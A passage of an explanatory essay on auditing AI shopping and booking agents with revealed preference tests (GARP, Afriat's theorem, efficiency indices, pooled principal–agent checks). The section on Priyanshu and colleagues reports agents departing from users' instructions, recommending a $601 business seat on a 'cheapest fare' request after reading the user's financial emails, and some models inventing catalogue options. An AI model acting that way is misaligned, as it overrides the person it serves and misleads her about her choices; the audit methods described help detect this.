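# Testing whether an AI agent's choices are consistent with its principal's preferences

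## What it means for an agent's choices to fit someone else's preferences

Revealed preference analysis, a branch of economics, infers what people want from what they choose. Economists developed it for shoppers and households, but it applies to any record of choices, including the purchases, bookings and investments an AI agent makes for somebody else. An auditor can use such a record to check whether the agent's choices could have come from the preferences of the person it was working for.

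Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book her a flight from Denver to Chicago, and it picks one from a couple of hundred fares and sends her the confirmation. If the flight suits her, she may never learn that a better one was available. If it doesn't, she cannot tell whether the agent misunderstood her preferences or every other flight that day was worse. She can learn almost nothing from one booking about whether the agent's choices fit her preferences, but she could learn a good deal from forty bookings if she also knew which flights were on offer each time.

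The traveller is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent, an AI system, makes choices. Both terms come from the economics of delegation, where the usual worry is that the person hired has interests of their own, like a broker on commission. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, applies that worry to AI and asks whose preferences an agent implements when it chooses for a human. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, stress a more innocent problem, that people often cannot put what they want into words. A traveller who gets a bad seat cannot tell which of these problems caused it.

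People do hand over choices of this kind, though cautiously. By October 2026, more than 10 million people had used Muse, a personal agent from Meta that helps them shop (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). In a survey by the payments company Visa (2026), 72% of US consumers had used an AI assistant, but only 23% trusted AI to handle payments for them.

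One reason for the caution is that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, as Osmonbekov reports, so Meta has a stake in what Muse's users buy. Another is that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how such products work, as Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the CMA (2026), warned when Muse launched in the UK. This gap is much of the reason a test that needs only the agent's choices is appealing, since the principal, or someone she hires, can run it without seeing inside the model.

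### Preferences read from choices

Testing an agent is fairly easy when the testers know the right answer. Visa wrote 15 shopping scenarios, fixed the customer's requirements for each in advance (such as a television's budget, video format and suitability for games), and gave 22 AI models three attempts at each scenario. The models passed 57.2% of the runs. Testers have no such list of requirements for a real principal, and her past choices are often the best substitute.

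The idea of inferring preferences from choices goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938. Economists at the time explained purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that goods gave the buyer, but nobody could measure utility reliably. Samuelson started from the purchases instead. If a shopper chooses one product when she could have had another, she shows that she prefers it, and as long as her preferences stay the same, she should not choose the other when both are available again.

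A choice problem is a set of options from which someone picks one. When the options form a list, like the flights on a results page, the set is also called a menu. Many problems in economics have too many options to list, because the chooser is dividing money among goods. Suppose the traveller has $600 for a trip, a hotel night costs $100 and a good dinner costs $50. Her budget set is every combination of nights and dinners that she can buy for $600 or less. If she picks four nights and four dinners, she spends all $600, but she could have bought five nights and two dinners for the same amount. Economists say that the bundle she chose is revealed preferred to the other, because she chose it when she could afford either. Her choice does not show how she would rank a full week at the hotel, which she could not afford.

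The auditor needs to know which options were available as well as which one was chosen. This is notoriously difficult with human shoppers, because a receipt does not list what the customer considered but did not buy. It can be easier with an AI agent, because the operator can log every search result the agent retrieved, but it can also be harder, because the agent may be wrong about what the options are. *Choice via AI* (2026) formally models an agent that may misread the set of options and recommend something that is not in it. This has also happened in practice. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models fixed catalogues of flights, insurance plans and graduate programmes. Some Gemini models invented entries so often that the researchers had to exclude 5 of their 39 combinations of model and catalogue. The auditor has to set aside choices of nonexistent options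 and count them separately, because they reveal no preference.

### Coherence, agreement and benefit

Saying that an agent "chose well" can mean that its choices were consistent with one another, that they matched the principal's preferences, or that they benefited her. An agent can succeed at one of these and fail at another, so an auditor needs to distinguish them.

A chooser's choices are coherent if they could all have come from a single stable preference. An agent that picks an overnight flight over a daytime one, the daytime flight over a non-stop, and the non-stop over the overnight flight has chosen in a cycle that no ranking of the three flights could produce. Checking for cycles requires no knowledge of the principal. For choices from budget sets, Afriat's theorem provides a mechanical way to check.

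Agreement means that the agent's choices fit the principal's preference, not merely some preference. Suppose, as an invented example, that three flights serve a route: an overnight flight with a long stop for $120, a daytime flight with a short stop for $210, and a non-stop for $380. The principal will pay $90 extra to sleep in her own bed, but she thinks the non-stop is a waste of money and would rather fly overnight. The agent ranks flights by how long they take, so it puts the non-stop first, while she puts it last.

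| Flights on offer | Principal would pick | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight, daytime | Daytime | Daytime |
| Daytime, non-stop | Daytime | Non-stop |
| Overnight, non-stop | Overnight | Non-stop |
| All three | Daytime | Non-stop |

The agent is coherent. Every pick follows from one ranking (non-stop, then daytime, then overnight), and no amount of further data of this kind would reveal a contradiction. But it spends up to $260 more on a single trip than she would have. The two agree in the top row, where no non-stop is available, so an auditor who looked only at such days would conclude that the agent served her faithfully.

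If an agent's choices fit its principal's stable preferences, they all fit a single ranking and are therefore coherent. This means an incoherent agent cannot fully agree with a principal whose preferences are stable, though a coherent agent may also disagree with her by following a different ranking. If the principal's own choices go in circles, there is no single ranking for the agent to agree with, so the auditor should check for this before blaming the agent.

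Agreement is also less definite in practice than the table suggests, because the table gives the principal's ranking, while an auditor has only some of her choices. Crawford and De Rock (2013) point out in their survey, *Empirical Revealed Preference*, that many different preferences usually fit the same data. If the principal has only ever chosen between the overnight and the daytime flight, her choices don't show whether she loves or hates the non-stop. The auditor can establish only whether at least one preference fits both the principal's choices and the agent's.

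Neither property guarantees that the choices were good for the principal. People choose in haste, on bad information, or against their own better judgement. A traveller who always books the tightest connection, and regularly misses it, has revealed a preference for tight connections. An agent that copies her will pass a test of agreement even though she will keep missing connections. The same test would fail an agent that booked a later connection without telling her, even if that got her home. Revealed preference methods take the principal's preferences as the standard, so an auditor cannot determine by comparing choices whether an agent should ever depart from those preferences for her own good.

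Experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues illustrate how the three questions can have different answers in actual models. They invented 32 users who differed in wealth, employment, health and other traits, gave the agents access to each user's profile or inbox, and had every user make the same request. The flight catalogue held 200 fares between Denver and Chicago, from $91 to $883. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain with usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect. When it could consult the full profile, the flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to poor users.

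This behaviour can be coherent, since an agent that reliably moves rich users up a cabin class could pass every consistency check that economists have devised. It also doesn't clearly harm anyone. Wealthy travellers may well want the better seat, and Priyanshu and colleagues say that they cannot measure whether the more expensive recommendations left users worse off. An auditor could judge agreement only against the preferences expressed in the request, because the users were synthetic and had no past choices to compare with.

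Some requests did state a preference. In one, the user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. The agent recommended a $91 economy ticket when it had no personal data, but a $601 business-class seat after reading three emails about the user's finances. When users asked for the cheapest option, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to low-income ones. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so the failure is much worse in some models than in others. Where it occurs, the agent's choice conflicts with what the user said she wanted, even if she would have enjoyed the seat.

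That verdict depends on taking "cheapest" literally, and people do not always mean it that way. Ellis and Huang imagine a traveller who tells her agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an enormous layover, which she would have ruled out had she thought of it. The agent followed her instruction, but she is unhappy with the result. In the Chicago case, the agent departed from its instruction, but the principal might conceivably be pleased. An auditor who had only the instruction would pass the first agent and fail the second. Knowing what the principal did on earlier trips helps the auditor judge whether she would accept the layover to save money.

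### What the auditor has to work with

The best case is a record of choices by both the agent and the principal, ideally on the same or similar problems. Suleymanov calls this the laboratory setting. Someone usually has to arrange it, either by asking the principal to make choices or by constructing an artificial principal whose preferences are known by design. The auditor can then check each record for coherence and compare the two. If the choices closely match, the agent may share the principal's preferences, or it may be obeying her despite its own.

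Often the only choices available are the agent's. A company that handed its travel bookings to an agent two years ago may have no recent choices of its own. In this situation, Suleymanov's field setting, the auditor can still test whether the agent's choices are coherent but can't compare them with the company's. To conclude anything more, the auditor has to make assumptions about how the agent chooses.

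An evaluator can also mistake one party's choices for the other's. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), which uses data on 31 million users of the Chinese travel platform Ctrip, found that customers use its AI assistant mainly to explore, and move back and forth between the chat and ordinary search before they order. A purchase at the end of such a session is partly the customer's own choice from a list the assistant helped to shape, so it is poor evidence of what the assistant would have bought on its own.

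Nearly every principal also supplies written instructions, which are easy to collect. Ellis and Huang had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would face similar pairs on their behalf. An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of their later ones, and an agent that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. The difference is modest, and these participants could look back at their choices while writing, which someone writing a quick request to a travel agent cannot do. The more encouraging result for an auditor is that two past choices were enough to predict later ones as well as the whole written instruction did, so even a short record of what the principal did is worth asking for.

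An auditor usually starts by collecting choices from the agent and, where possible, from the principal, on problems whose options are on record. The auditor then checks each party's choices separately for coherence, since there is little point in comparing preferences that one of them may not have. Repeated trials need care at this stage because some apparent incoherence will be noise. In Visa's tests, a model passed all three attempts at a scenario only 34.2% of the time. Together with the overall pass rate, this implies that the same model both passed and failed the same scenario at least a third of the time.

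The auditor then compares the agent's choices with the principal's and calculates the comparison's power, which is the probability that it would detect an agent whose preferences differ from the principal's. It is better to calculate power before collecting any data. In the flight example, a hundred days without a non-stop flight would have had no power against an agent that cares only about speed. Finally, the auditor interprets the result. A failed test may reflect a different preference, but it may also reflect a misread menu, a mistaken belief about the flights, or chance. A pass covers only the kinds of problem that the auditor included.

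## Checking whether a set of choices fits any single preference

Suppose a company lets an AI agent spend $12 a week on coffee, tea and juice for the office kitchen. Prices change weekly, and an auditor has three weeks of orders. Each row shows one week's prices, the agent's order, and what each of the three orders would have cost that week.

| Week | Prices (coffee, tea, juice) | Order placed | Cost of order 1 | Cost of order 2 | Cost of order 3 |
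|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2, $1, $3 | 4, 1, 1 | $12 | $9 | $15 |
| 2 | $3, $2, $1 | 1, 4, 1 | $15 | $12 | $9 |
| 3 | $1, $3, $2 | 1, 1, 4 | $9 | $15 | $12 |

In week 1 the agent spent $12 on order 1, although order 2 would have cost $9. Order 1 is therefore directly revealed preferred to order 2. The preference is strict because the agent could have bought order 2 and spent the remaining $3 on more drinks. By the same reasoning, order 2 is strictly revealed preferred to order 3, and order 3 to order 1.

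Together, the three comparisons form a cycle that no ranking can fit, with order 1 above order 2, order 2 above order 3, and order 3 above order 1. An auditor who compares the orders only two at a time will miss the cycle, because the choices within each pair are consistent. For example, the agent took order 1 over order 2 in week 1, and it didn't reverse that choice in week 2, because order 1 would then have cost $15.

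To catch such cycles, the auditor has to follow chains of comparisons. One bundle is revealed preferred to another if a chain of direct comparisons, of any length, leads from the first to the second. The full set of these links is called the transitive closure of the direct comparisons. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B, then A cost at least as much as B whenever the chooser bought B. The office agent violates GARP because order 1 is revealed preferred to order 3 by way of order 2, yet the agent bought order 3 in a week when order 1 was $3 cheaper.

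Samuelson's original version of this condition, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), covers only pairs of choices. According to *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003), he believed that it was enough to recover a utility function. Hendrik Houthakker extended it to longer chains in 1950 with the strong axiom (SARP). Varian's (1982) version, GARP, also allows ties, so a chooser who likes two bundles equally can buy either without failing the test.

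With only two goods, pairwise checks are enough, because any longer cycle contains a contradiction between two of its bundles. This is why the office example needs its third good, and why an auditor who wants to know whether an agent's preferences are consistent over longer chains has to offer it at least three goods.

### Afriat's theorem

GARP is clearly necessary for coherence, since a chooser with one stable preference can't go round in a cycle with a strict step in it. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that it is also sufficient. Write pₜ for the prices at purchase t, xₜ for the bundle bought, and pₜ·xₛ for what the bundle from purchase s would have cost at purchase t. Afriat's theorem is that these three statements are equivalent:

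1. The choices satisfy GARP.
2. There are numbers Uₜ and λₜ, one pair for each purchase and every λₜ positive, such that Uₛ ≤ Uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·xₛ − pₜ·xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
3. Some continuous, increasing and concave utility function makes every chosen bundle the best one affordable at the time.

The conditions in the second statement are the Afriat inequalities. Uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought at purchase t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra dollar then. If another bundle would have cost $3 more, its utility can exceed Uₜ by at most 3λₜ. If it would have cost $3 less, its utility must be at least 3λₜ below Uₜ, because otherwise the chooser should have bought it and spent the $3 on something else.

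The office example shows how a violation of GARP makes the inequalities impossible to solve. The three comparisons with a cheaper order require

U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁, U₃ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂, and U₁ ≤ U₃ − 3λ₃.

Adding the inequalities cancels the utilities and leaves 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃). This is false because every λ is positive, so no utility function of this kind fits the agent's orders.

When the inequalities do have a solution, the auditor can build a utility function from it. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, work through a consumer who buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), then (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), then (2, 1) at prices (2, 1). Utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0, with λ values of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, satisfy every inequality. Putting those numbers into the right-hand side of the inequality gives one formula per purchase for the value of any bundle (a, b):

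- a/8 + b/4
- a/2 + b/2 − 3/2
- a + b/2 − 5/2

The utility of a bundle is the lowest of the three values. For (2, 2) they are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5, so its utility is 0.5, as it should be. This construction works because the formula for purchase t is at most Uₜ for any bundle the consumer could afford then. The lowest of the three values can't be higher than that, so no affordable bundle has a higher utility than the one she bought.

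The hard part of the theorem is showing that GARP guarantees a solution. Fostel and colleagues give a short argument for data without ties. At least one bundle must have been the cheapest of all the observed bundles when the consumer bought it. Otherwise, one could step from each bundle to another that was cheaper when the consumer bought the first, and because there are finitely many bundles, these steps would eventually form a cycle that GARP forbids. Fostel and colleagues set that cheapest bundle aside and solve the inequalities for the others by repeating the same procedure. They then put it back with a utility low enough to respect all the upper limits on it, and a λ large enough for the inequalities to allow the other bundles' utilities. Such a λ exists because the other bundles all cost more. In Polisson and Renou's example this bundle is (2, 1), which has the lowest utility and the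 largest λ. Ties need a longer argument because λ has no effect when two bundles cost the same.

The utility function in the third statement is concave, which means, roughly, that the chooser likes a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. Requiring concavity does not make the test stricter for a finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets, because if any utility function fits them, a concave one does too, provided that the chooser can always be made a little better off. (Without that proviso, a chooser who was indifferent between everything would pass with any purchases.) A shopper who dislikes mixtures will spend nearly everything on one good or the other, so she never buys a bundle from the region where her preferences conflict with concavity. Samuelson wrote that such points are "shrouded in eternal darkness". Polisson and Renou add that choices reveal only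 a ranking, so the analyst can space the utility numbers freely, with smaller and smaller gaps towards the top, like the 0, 1/2 and 3/4 above. When budgets are not straight lines, as with bulk discounts, this freedom no longer guarantees a concave function. Concavity then becomes testable, as Crawford and De Rock explain.

The constructed function is not necessarily the agent's actual utility function. Fostel and colleagues warn that if, when the agent chose each bundle, none of the other observed bundles was affordable, the same method can produce utility functions that rank the bundles in any order. Such data satisfy GARP only because they contain no comparisons between the observed bundles.

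Still, the equivalence is useful to an auditor because, if a model's choices satisfy GARP, no further test of the same data can show that they are inconsistent with maximising some utility function. Checking only for a few known biases gives no such guarantee. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using theorems of this type to evaluate language models because this requires no correct answers or human ratings.

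### Running the check

The most direct procedure follows the definition of GARP:

1. Calculate the cost of every bundle at every set of prices, as in the office table.
2. Mark the pair (t, s) if bundle s would have cost no more than the bundle bought at purchase t.
3. Take each purchase k in turn and go through all the pairs. If (t, k) and (k, s) both have marks, mark (t, s) as well. This is Warshall's algorithm, and it produces the transitive closure.
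4. For each marked pair (t, s), check whether bundle t was strictly cheaper than bundle s at purchase s. If it was, GARP fails.

In the office example, the auditor starts with marks for (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1). The third step adds (1, 3), because (1, 2) and (2, 3) are both marked. In the fourth step, the auditor finds that order 1 would have cost $9 in week 3, when the agent spent $12 on order 3.

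The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of purchases. For 100 purchases that is about a million, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. *A Note on Testing Axioms of Revealed Preference* (Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma) gives an algorithm whose running time grows only with the square, though few audits will be large enough to need it.

Alternatively, the auditor can give the Afriat inequalities to a linear programming solver. A hundred purchases produce 200 unknowns and 9,900 inequalities. Solvers can't handle the requirement that λ be strictly positive, so the auditor usually requires each λ to be at least 1 instead. This doesn't change whether a solution exists, because multiplying every U and λ by the same positive number leaves the inequalities intact. The linear program is slower than Warshall's algorithm, but it also supplies a set of utility levels,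 which Crawford and De Rock count as an advantage.

Either way, the data have to be fairly complete. Crawford and De Rock note that if the auditor is missing every price or every quantity for just one good, some values for the missing data will always make the data pass, so the test is worthless. The purchases also have to come from what is supposed to be one chooser. Andrews suggests giving a language model a fixed role for each batch of problems, since there is no reason to expect its choices as a grocery shopper and as a retirement saver to fit the same preference.

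The procedure also works outside shopping. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, applies it to radars that divide their time among several targets, with a "price" for tracking each one. An auditor can run the same check on an agent that allocates staff hours or computing time, as long as the auditor knows the limit the agent faced and how much each use counted against it. Krishnamurthy also describes a version for nonlinear budgets. Instead of comparing costs, the auditor checks whether each bundle fell within the other purchase's budget, and the rest of the procedure stays the same.

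### Measuring the size of a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail condition. An agent that once spends $100 when a bundle it had shown it preferred cost $99.50 fails just as the office agent does. Afriat therefore proposed a measure of how badly a set of choices fails, the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. (It is the efficiency index for short.)

The efficiency index is calculated using a number e between 0 and 1. A bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than e times what the chooser spent, so lowering e shrinks every budget by the same proportion and removes comparisons. The index is the highest e at which the violations disappear or, where ties make that ambiguous, the limit that such values approach. In the office example, e = 0.9 shrinks each budget to $10.80. The $9 alternatives are still affordable, so the cycle remains. At e = 0.75 the budgets are exactly $9, every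 comparison becomes a tie, and GARP holds, so the index is 0.75. A program can find the index by repeatedly halving the range of possible values and running the GARP check each time. Ten rounds narrow the range to about 0.001.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, objected that a single number doesn't show which purchases are responsible for the inconsistency. His alternative gives each purchase its own efficiency level and shrinks only the budgets that need it. For the office agent, shrinking one of the three weekly budgets by slightly more than a quarter is enough. Varian applied the method to 38 long-term hospital patients who earned tokens and spent them on things like cigarettes, candy and milk, while the experimenters halved and doubled prices over seven weeks. Nine patients violated GARP. The worst of them had an efficiency index of 0.81, but by Varian's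 measure almost all of this came from the fifth week. The sixth week scored 0.99 and the other five were fully efficient. An auditor who found this pattern in an agent's record would want to examine week five before concluding anything about the agent in general.

Houtman and Maks (1985), in *Determining All Maximal Data Subsets Consistent with Revealed Preference*, look for the largest sets of choices that are consistent with one another. The auditor can use these to find the smallest number of choices that must be dropped to make the rest consistent. Dropping any one of the office agent's three orders breaks the cycle, so the minimum is one. This number is easy to explain to a client, but Varian points out that it counts a choice that violates the condition by a cent the same as one that violates it by half the budget.

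The money pump index measures how much a trader could make from the agent's inconsistent choices. Suppose the office prices kept repeating the same three-week cycle. A trader could buy order 2 at week 1's prices, order 3 at week 2's, and order 1 at week 3's, for $9 each. The trader could then sell each order to the agent in the week when the agent pays $12 for it. The trader would make $9 on $36 of sales, so the index is 0.25.

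The efficiency index is still by far the most common of these measures, mainly because it is easy to compute. *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests* (Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues) gives an exact algorithm for it that runs in polynomial time, but proves that Varian's index and the Houtman-Maks count are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm computes them quickly for every large data set. Varian's own procedure is fast, but it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest adjustment. *Computing Revealed Preference Goodness of fit Measures with Integer Programming* (Demuynck and Rehbeck, 2021) uses integer programming to find the exact values. With a few dozen choices from an agent, I wouldn't expect computing time to determine which measure an auditor reports.

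### What an efficiency index of 0.8 means

Researchers often describe a consumer with an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of her income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that this is wrong. Wasting money means that she could have done equally well for less. But if her choices violate GARP, no utility function fits them, so it is unclear what "equally well" could mean.

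Echenique shows that the efficiency index also doesn't measure how much a consumer could have saved by buying the same bundles on different days. In his example, scaled up here to budgets of $100 a day, a consumer buys bundle A on day 1 and bundle B on day 2. B would have cost $50 on day 1, and A would have cost $80 on day 2. The efficiency index is 0.8, which would correspond to a saving of 20%, but swapping the days would have cut her total spending from $200 to $130, a saving of 35%.

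Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index with a more careful reading. If it is 0.8, then under some utility function the chooser could never have saved materially more than 20% on any purchase while reaching the same utility. Under any well-behaved utility function, she could have saved about 20% or more on at least one purchase. Echenique accepts this wording and recommends it to other researchers. So an auditor can report that, on any consistent account of what the agent wanted, it overpaid by about a fifth at least once, but not that it wasted a fifth of the budget.

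A perfect score also doesn't show that the agent spent the money economically over time. Polisson and Quah describe a consumer who buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2. She could have saved money by making the larger purchase when prices were low, but her choices satisfy GARP. She may have wanted more the second time because she had guests. The test checks only whether she got what she wanted cheaply at the prices of the day, not whether she wanted more at a time when prices were low.

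Echenique's second objection matters more for comparing agents. He imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, with the same two conflicting preferences. Alice follows one of them in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates every period. Both have an efficiency index of 0.8. The index scores each cycle by its weakest link and the whole record by its worst cycle, so a single lapse can lower it as much as constant switching. The Houtman-Maks count does distinguish Alice from Bob, because making their choices consistent requires dropping only one of Alice's ten choices but five of Bob's.

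The index can even rise as a consumer becomes less stable, making the consumer appear more rational. In another of Echenique's examples, with four goods, the consumer again switches between two preferences. As the distance between them (measured by how differently they divide spending) grows from 1 to about 1.41, the index rises from 0.42 to 0.50. Echenique notes that Varian's index and the money pump index have the same problem, so changing measures does not fully solve it.

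Scores also depend on the budgets. Echenique describes a consumer with two fixed, conflicting preferences who scores about 0.2 when a discount moves from the third good to the second, but shows no violation when it moves from the third good to the first. An auditor therefore can't compare two agents' scores unless both agents faced the same budgets.

These objections are convincing about comparisons, but they don't apply to GARP itself, which either holds or fails. Echenique advises reporting several measures side by side. For an agent, a sensible minimum would be the result of the GARP check, the efficiency index and the Houtman-Maks count. If the auditor needs to find the source of a problem, the report could also include Varian's purchase-by-purchase values. The indices have no natural cut-off, so any cut-off needs a separate justification.

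### When an index of 1 hides a violation

An efficiency index of 1 does not guarantee that the choices satisfy GARP. Suppose an agent buys (1, 3) for $4 when both goods cost $1, so (3, 1) would also have cost $4. Later the first good costs $2 and the second $1, and the agent buys (3, 1) for $7, although (1, 3) would have cost only $5. The first purchase shows that the agent likes (1, 3) at least as much as (3, 1), and the second shows that it strictly prefers (3, 1). This is a substantial violation of GARP, but shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, puts (3, 1) out of reach at the first purchase. That removes the cycle, so the index is 1.

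Test designers can easily create ties like this by accident because they like round prices and whole units. Andrews proves that random prices prevent such ties under certain conditions. The prices for each problem must come from continuous distributions, independently of the other problems. The chooser must spend the entire budget. Income must be fixed or drawn independently of prices, and each choice must depend only on the prices and income in its own problem. Under these conditions, with probability one, the index equals 1 exactly when GARP holds.

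The proof first rules out ties, in which a bundle from one purchase would cost exactly the whole budget at another. For a tie to occur, the second purchase's prices must lie exactly on a plane in the space of possible prices, and a continuous random draw has zero probability of landing there. Without ties, every comparison in a cycle is strict, so the alternative at each step costs a fraction of the budget below 1. The largest of these fractions is an upper limit on the index, so the index is also below 1.

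An auditor should be careful about two of the conditions. If the agent answers all the problems in one conversation, its later choices may depend on earlier prices, so starting a new session for each problem is safer. An agent that can buy only whole units will often have money left over. Prices rounded to the nearest cent aren't strictly continuous, although ties will be rare if the prices have enough digits. The simplest precaution is to run the GARP check itself and report the result next to the index. The money pump index also avoids the problem, because it is positive exactly when GARP fails, but Andrews hesitates to recommend it for training models because it can jump when a choice changes only slightly.

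### Choices from a list

Many agents pick one option from a list, such as a flight or an insurance plan, rather than dividing a budget among goods. The check is simpler in this case. The option the agent picks is revealed preferred to everything else on the menu. WARP requires that if the agent picks A when B is available, it never picks B when A is available. SARP forbids cycles of any length in these revealed preferences.

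The earlier cycle of flight choices (overnight over daytime, daytime over non-stop, non-stop over overnight) fails SARP, but it passes WARP if each menu contains only two flights, because no pair appears twice. If the agent also chooses from a menu of all three flights, its choices fail WARP too, because whichever flight it picks is one it rejected in a two-flight menu. More generally, when the auditor has the agent's choice from every pair and every trio of options, passing WARP is enough to show that the choices fit a single preference.

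The same algorithm works when the agent chooses from lists. The auditor marks the pair (A, B) if the agent picked A from a list that included B, then marks (A, C) whenever (A, B) and (B, C) are both marked, and repeats this until there are no new pairs to mark. The auditor then looks for two different options that are each revealed preferred to the other. The efficiency index has no direct counterpart for lists, because a list has no budget to shrink, but the Houtman-Maks count applies unchanged.

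Indifference is harder to deal with for lists than for budgets. When the office agent passed up a $9 order, the $3 difference proved that its preference was strict, but a choice from a list provides no such evidence. If the auditor allows for indifference, no set of choices can fail the test, because the agent might like all the flights equally. SARP avoids this by assuming that the agent is never indifferent between two options, so an agent that breaks ties at random can fail without being incoherent in any way that matters to its principal. Some lists allow firmer conclusions. Cosaert and Demuynck, in *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets*, derive the conditions for utility maximisation when the options are a limited number of bundles of goods, as when a shop sells only fixed packages.

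## Testing the principal's and the agent's choices together

If the principal's choices and the agent's choices each satisfy GARP, each set fits some utility function, but not necessarily the same one. To find out whether one function could fit both, the auditor runs a pooled test, which combines the two records into a single list and repeats the GARP check as if one chooser had made every purchase.

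Afriat's theorem applies to any list of prices and chosen bundles, no matter who chose the bundles. One preference can therefore account for both the principal's and the agent's choices if and only if their pooled data satisfy GARP.

The pooled test is harder to pass than the separate ones because it adds comparisons between the two records. With 20 choices from each party, there are 380 comparisons within each record and 800 between them. The pooled test also includes every comparison from the separate tests, so if either party fails alone, the pooled test fails too, whether or not the two disagree. The auditor therefore checks each record separately first.

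### Two coherent choosers who disagree

Suppose an office manager and her agent each have $10 to spend on coffee and tea, which they can buy in any quantity. The auditor gives both the same two budgets. In one, coffee costs $2 a pound and tea costs $1 a pound, and in the other the prices are swapped. Each bundle below lists pounds of coffee, then pounds of tea.

| Buyer and bundle | Prices when bought (coffee, tea) | Cost at $2, $1 | Cost at $1, $2 |
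|---|---|---|---|
| Manager: (4, 2) | $2, $1 | $10 | $8 |
| Manager: (6, 2) | $1, $2 | $14 | $10 |
| Agent: (2, 6) | $2, $1 | $10 | $14 |
| Agent: (2, 4) | $1, $2 | $8 | $10 |

The manager's choices are coherent. She bought (6, 2) when (4, 2) would have cost only $8, so she prefers (6, 2), and she couldn't afford (6, 2) when she bought (4, 2). The agent's choices are coherent for the same reason, with (2, 6) preferred to (2, 4). Each set of choices has an efficiency index of 1.

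The pooled data fail the test. The manager bought (4, 2) when the agent's (2, 4) would have cost $8, and the agent bought (2, 4) when the manager's (4, 2) would have cost $8. A utility function that fitted both parties would have to rank each bundle strictly above the other. The combined efficiency index is 0.8, because shrinking every budget to $8 turns both comparisons into ties and removes the contradiction.

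This failure proves that the manager and the agent have no utility function in common, provided that the record is accurate and each party chose what it preferred. It doesn't show which of them is at fault, because dropping either the agent's (2, 4) or the manager's (4, 2) makes the remaining choices consistent. Since the manager's preferences are the standard in an audit, it makes sense to keep all her choices and count the fewest of the agent's that must be dropped. Here that is one out of two. This is the Houtman-Maks count, except that only the agent's choices can be dropped.

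The combined index of 0.8 doesn't measure how different the two parties' preferences are. If the agent had bought (0, 5) instead of (2, 4), and so no coffee when coffee was cheap, the index would still be 0.8. This is because the manager's (4, 2) would still have cost $8 of the agent's $10, and the index depends on the weakest comparison in the cycle. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, objects to using such indices to compare people because they record only the smallest adjustment that removes the violations, and so tend to understate how much preferences differ.

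### Why the budgets have to cross

When coffee cost $2, the manager bought (4, 2) and the agent bought (2, 6). These choices are consistent with GARP because both bundles cost exactly $10, so someone who liked them equally could have bought either. No set of choices from a single budget can violate GARP. A person who valued a pound of coffee exactly twice as much as a pound of tea would be indifferent between all the ways of spending $10 at those prices, so they could choose any of them.

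The auditor has to change the relative prices so that the budgets cross, with each containing some bundles that the other doesn't. Changing only the amount of money doesn't help. If the auditor doubles the budget to $20 and leaves the prices alone, the same preference still explains every choice.

The manager has $10 to spend when coffee is $2 a pound, and the agent has $10 when tea is $2. Their budget lines cross at 3⅓ pounds of each good. Any bundle on the manager's line with more than 3⅓ pounds of coffee would cost less than $10 at the agent's prices, and any bundle on the agent's line with less than 3⅓ pounds of coffee would cost less than $10 at the manager's prices. The manager bought 4 pounds of coffee and 2 of tea, and the agent bought 2 of coffee and 4 of tea, so each rejected the other's bundle even though it cost less than their own.

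The verdict changes if the auditor assumes that every budget has a single best bundle (single-valued demand). The appropriate test is then SARP, which treats any affordable bundle that the chooser passed up as strictly worse than the chosen one. When coffee costs $2, the manager chose (4, 2) over (2, 6) and the agent did the reverse. Those two choices are enough to violate SARP, so a contradiction no longer requires crossing budgets.

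The drawback of pooled SARP is that an agent fails if its choice differs at all from the principal's on a shared budget. If the manager buys 4 pounds of coffee and the agent buys 3.9, the agent fails. The manager would probably fail against her own choices if she saw the same budget twice, since few people divide money identically each time. SARP is more reasonable for short menus, where it is fair to expect the same pick, and it is the usual test there. If a principal picks the daytime flight from a menu and her agent picks the non-stop from the same menu, their choices fail pooled SARP on that menu alone.

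For budgets, the auditor can largely avoid the issue by drawing random prices separately for each party, since GARP and SARP give the same result when there are no exact ties.

### What a pass leaves open

Suppose a second agent buys (2, 6) when coffee costs $2 and (4, 3) when tea costs $2. Its rule is to spend 40% of the money on coffee at any prices. The manager spent 80% on coffee in one case and 60% in the other. The agent passes the pooled GARP test even though these look like different tastes.

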